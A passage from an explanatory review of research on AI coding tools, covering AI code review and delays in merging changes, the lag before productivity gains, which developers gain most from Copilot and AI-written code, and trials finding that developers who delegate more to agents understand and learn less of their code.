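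The comparison can't show that Bugbot caused either difference. Developers who write many small changes may be the most interested in an automatic reviewer, and the non-users' pull requests were more than five times as large on average. Jellyfish, which sells tools for measuring the effects of AI on engineering teams, acknowledges that the groups may have differed from the start. At most, the figures suggest that a faster first response from AI review doesn't help much when the change still has to wait for a person.

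At the company with the doubled target, pull requests that developers opened and marked as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than the same person's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. They did not go through more rounds of revision. AI review therefore did not remove the delay for changes that people still reviewed, although the company later began to approve some changes automatically.

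Most firms have barely tested AI code review. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms in the August data had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. The weak growth in finished work therefore doesn't show that AI review fails.

### Will the gap close?

Firms may need time to reorganise before they benefit from faster coding. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in American manufacturing, using data from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, and gains came later. The study covered industrial AI rather than coding agents, so it shows that such delays occur but not how long they will last in software.

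Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) suggests the same. In interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Anthropic sells Claude, and interviews with its customers can't establish how much they gained. One well-funded company took ten months to double its pull requests, which is more concrete evidence that results can come long after a decision to adopt AI.

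The tools have also spread quickly since most of these data were collected. The study of GitHub developers ends in March 2026, and the company study ends in April. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents opened 17% of all pull requests on GitHub in March and more than 40% in September. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the number of people using the Codex agent grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, though the fastest growth was among people who were not software developers.

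Using agents more does not necessarily close the gap, because it also gives reviewers more code to check. Chen and Stratton simulate firms' software output in the November version of their paper, which Woodruff summarises. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341%. Both figures depend on the paper's model of how firms produce software, and the higher one also depends on an improvement in review that no study has yet measured.

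## Who gains most, and do they still understand the code?

Studies disagree about who gains most from AI coding tools. Newer employees at Microsoft seemed to gain more from Copilot than longer-serving ones, while a large study of GitHub found clear gains only among experienced developers. Studies agree more about how well people understand the code. In two experiments, people who could leave more of the work to AI knew less about the code afterwards, though both experiments lasted only an hour or two.

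### Newer employees at Microsoft

In the abstract of their company trials, which found 26% more pull requests overall, Cui and colleagues say that less experienced developers used Copilot more and gained more from it. They had data on experience only for Microsoft. They divided its developers at the median length of service, which was between two and four years, and separately by job level. These are the estimated effects of using Copilot:

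| Group | Pull requests | Commits | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter service | +39% | +27% | +35% |
| Longer service | +13% | +8% | +9% |
| Junior level | +40% | +21% | +29% |
| Senior level | +7% | +16% | +13% |

The pattern is consistent, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. The three measures also come from the same people, so they aren't independent evidence.

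The difference is clearer when Cui and colleagues compare everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who wasn't. The offer raised pull requests by 15% among newer employees and lowered them by 5% among longer-serving ones, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Part of the gap arose because newer employees were more likely to try Copilot and to keep using it. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that offering Copilot helped newer employees more, but weaker evidence that they gained more from using it.

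### Experienced developers on GitHub

Daniotti et al. (*Science*, 2026) looked for AI-written code in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. About 100,000 of the developers were in the United States and the rest in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. Most AI-written code carries no label, so the researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to recognise it.

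The classifier needed examples of both human-written and AI-written code. According to an earlier version of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), most of the human examples were Python functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. For each one, a language model described in English what the function did, and a second model wrote a new function from the description. This produced pairs of functions that did the same job, one written by a human and the other by AI.

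The classifier converts each function into a list of numbers that reflects its tokens, comments and how data passes between variables, then uses those numbers to estimate the probability that AI wrote it. When given one human-written and one AI-written function it had not seen before, it gave the AI-written one the higher probability about 96% of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with AI.

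Even a good classifier makes mistakes, so Daniotti and colleagues corrected the totals:

AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and mistakenly flags 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 34% of all functions, the estimated AI-written share is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 30%.

The estimated share of Python functions written by AI in the United States rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024, when the data end. The word "currently" in the abstract therefore refers to a time about two years ago, before coding agents spread.

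To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared each developer's commits in quarters when they used more AI with those in quarters when they used less. Going from no AI to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more among senior developers. The change was not statistically significant for early-career developers, although the newest GitHub users had AI write 37% of their functions, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

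These results don't prove that AI caused the increase, because developers may use more AI in quarters when they have more code to write. The classifier doesn't seem to have created the effect. In data from before 2022, when nearly everything it flagged was a false alarm, a higher AI share was not associated with significantly more commits. Errors in measuring each person's AI use probably make the estimates too low.

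In *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, an article from Complexity Science Hub, the institute that led the study, Daniotti says "Beginners hardly benefit at all". That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because an effect can be real but too small or too variable for a study to detect.

### How both results can be true

The two studies define experience differently. An engineer who joined Microsoft in 2021 after 15 years elsewhere counts as a newer employee in the trial. The GitHub study measures experience by years of activity on the site, so its newest users may include students and hobbyists. Microsoft's junior developers have passed a job interview and have colleagues who review their code. Some might count as experienced on GitHub.

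The tools and outcomes differ too. The Microsoft trial tested the code completion tools of 2022 and 2023 and counted pull requests at work. The GitHub study covered AI-written code from any tool up to the end of 2024 and counted commits to public Python projects. It looked only at functions that were mostly new or rewritten, so a developer who mainly accepts short suggestions inside their own functions might save a lot of time but hardly be counted as an AI user.

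The findings may also conflict less than they seem to in the abstracts, because both the difference at Microsoft and the lack of an effect among newer GitHub users are uncertain.

"Experience" can also mean either general skill or familiarity with the task, which may affect the gain in opposite ways. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI-generated code and spot its mistakes, so general skill should increase the gain. Familiarity with the task seems to reduce it, since developers in METR's first trial slowed down more on familiar tasks. If both are true, the largest gains may go to skilled developers working on something new to them. That would fit the results so far, but none of these studies tested it directly.

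Agents may have changed the pattern again. Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised commits by a larger percentage among less active developers, though less active developers aren't necessarily less experienced.

### Do people understand code that an agent wrote for them?

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot in an experiment with 54 computer science students, who had been coding for about five years on average. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly assigned half of them an agent that edited their files. The other half got a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

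The students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code, with access only to short extracts of it. The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

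| Question | Agent | Chatbot | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two versions is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if it changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so students with the agent were only slightly better than chance at recognising their own code. That question is partly a test of memory, and people remember what they have typed. The agent group also had more to remember, with an average of 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83. The question about the code's purpose is better evidence of a loss of understanding.

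The last question shows no difference, although predicting the effect of a change is probably the most useful of these skills for someone maintaining the code. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the question may have been too easy, or that people who used the agent still understood how the website behaved.

In a more practical test, the students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own game. Everyone now had only the chatbot. The students who had used the agent scored an estimated 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

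Two opposite effects seem to explain why the groups did about equally well. The agent's users started with a more complete game, which raised their scores by an estimated 18 points, but their weaker understanding lowered their scores by about 20. These estimates are less certain than the overall comparison because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not the level of understanding.

The students also took a short quiz on web programming before the experiment. Among those who used the chatbot, students with higher quiz scores built better games. Among those who used the agent, quiz scores made no clear difference to the games but still predicted how well students understood the code. Studies that count commits or pull requests would not detect these differences in understanding.

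The students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent to the chatbot. One of them said, "I didn't have to think at all." The students were working for course credit on a game they would never need again, so they had little reason to study the code. A developer who is responsible for a payment system might read its code more carefully.

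### Learning a new library with and without AI

Understanding a program is different from learning a skill that carries over to the next one. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested skill learning in a randomized trial with 52 developers, more than half of whom had at least seven years of coding experience. All knew Python, but none had used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints a message every second while other functions run, and code that retrieves records and handles missing ones.

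Half of the developers had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Both groups could search the web. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without using AI. They knew about the quiz in advance but were told to finish the tasks as quickly as possible.

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Cohen's d was 0.74, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill developers need when they check an agent's work.

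The tasks took about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, an 8% difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The time limit probably hides some of the saving, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The median was three errors per person without AI and one with it. Some of these errors came directly from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the quiz tested.

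Anthropic's commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result, which reflects badly on the kind of product the company sells. The researchers had also registered their plan in advance. In the first pilot, however, 35% of the comparison group used AI although they were supposed to work without it, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

### Which ways of using AI preserved understanding?

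From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways in which people used the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
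| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well on the quiz as the group without AI and finished slightly sooner. Those who had AI write all the code were faster still but scored much lower. Copying the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it took longer and made no notable difference to the score, so typing alone doesn't seem to help.

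These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked how a library works may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. The 86% comes from two people and is no basis for recommending that method over the others.

In the web game experiment, students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who sent the next request, which accepted the changes automatically. The first group also had better quiz scores from the start, but still scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. Students who phrased their requests in programming terms averaged 74%, compared with 65% for those who copied the requirements, although their web programming skills were similar.

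Asking for explanations was not always associated with better understanding. The six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged only 64%. Across both experiments, the evidence best supports writing at least some of the code oneself and using AI for specific questions. Reading an agent's changes closely may help, but there is less evidence that it can replace writing code.

### From one hour to a career

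A quiz taken minutes after a task can't show what someone will know a year later. The effect could grow if developers miss the same kind of practice every day. It could also shrink, because people who work with a library for months have many more chances and a stronger reason to learn it. The developers in the Trio trial received a flat fee of $150 and might never use the library again.

Usage data can't fill this gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning but only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover many people but don't show what they learn. In the GitHub study, senior developers tried more new combinations of libraries as they used more AI, and the researchers took this as a sign that AI helps them expand their abilities. But in the Trio trial, everyone with AI completed tasks with a library they had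 never used, and they learned less about it than the group without AI. Using a new library is therefore weak evidence that a developer has learned it.

Both experiments also used older models, and neither compared a current agent with coding by hand. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people less to do. Better agents could also make some of the lost knowledge less important if developers always have one available for the next change. Developers would still need to understand enough to notice when the agent is wrong, and the Trio trial found the largest loss in that area.

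A more informative study would follow new developers for at least a year and occasionally ask them to find bugs without AI. Few developers would agree to go without AI for a year as a comparison group, so researchers might have to compare different ways of using it instead. Claude Code and ChatGPT already have modes designed for learning, which neither experiment tested.
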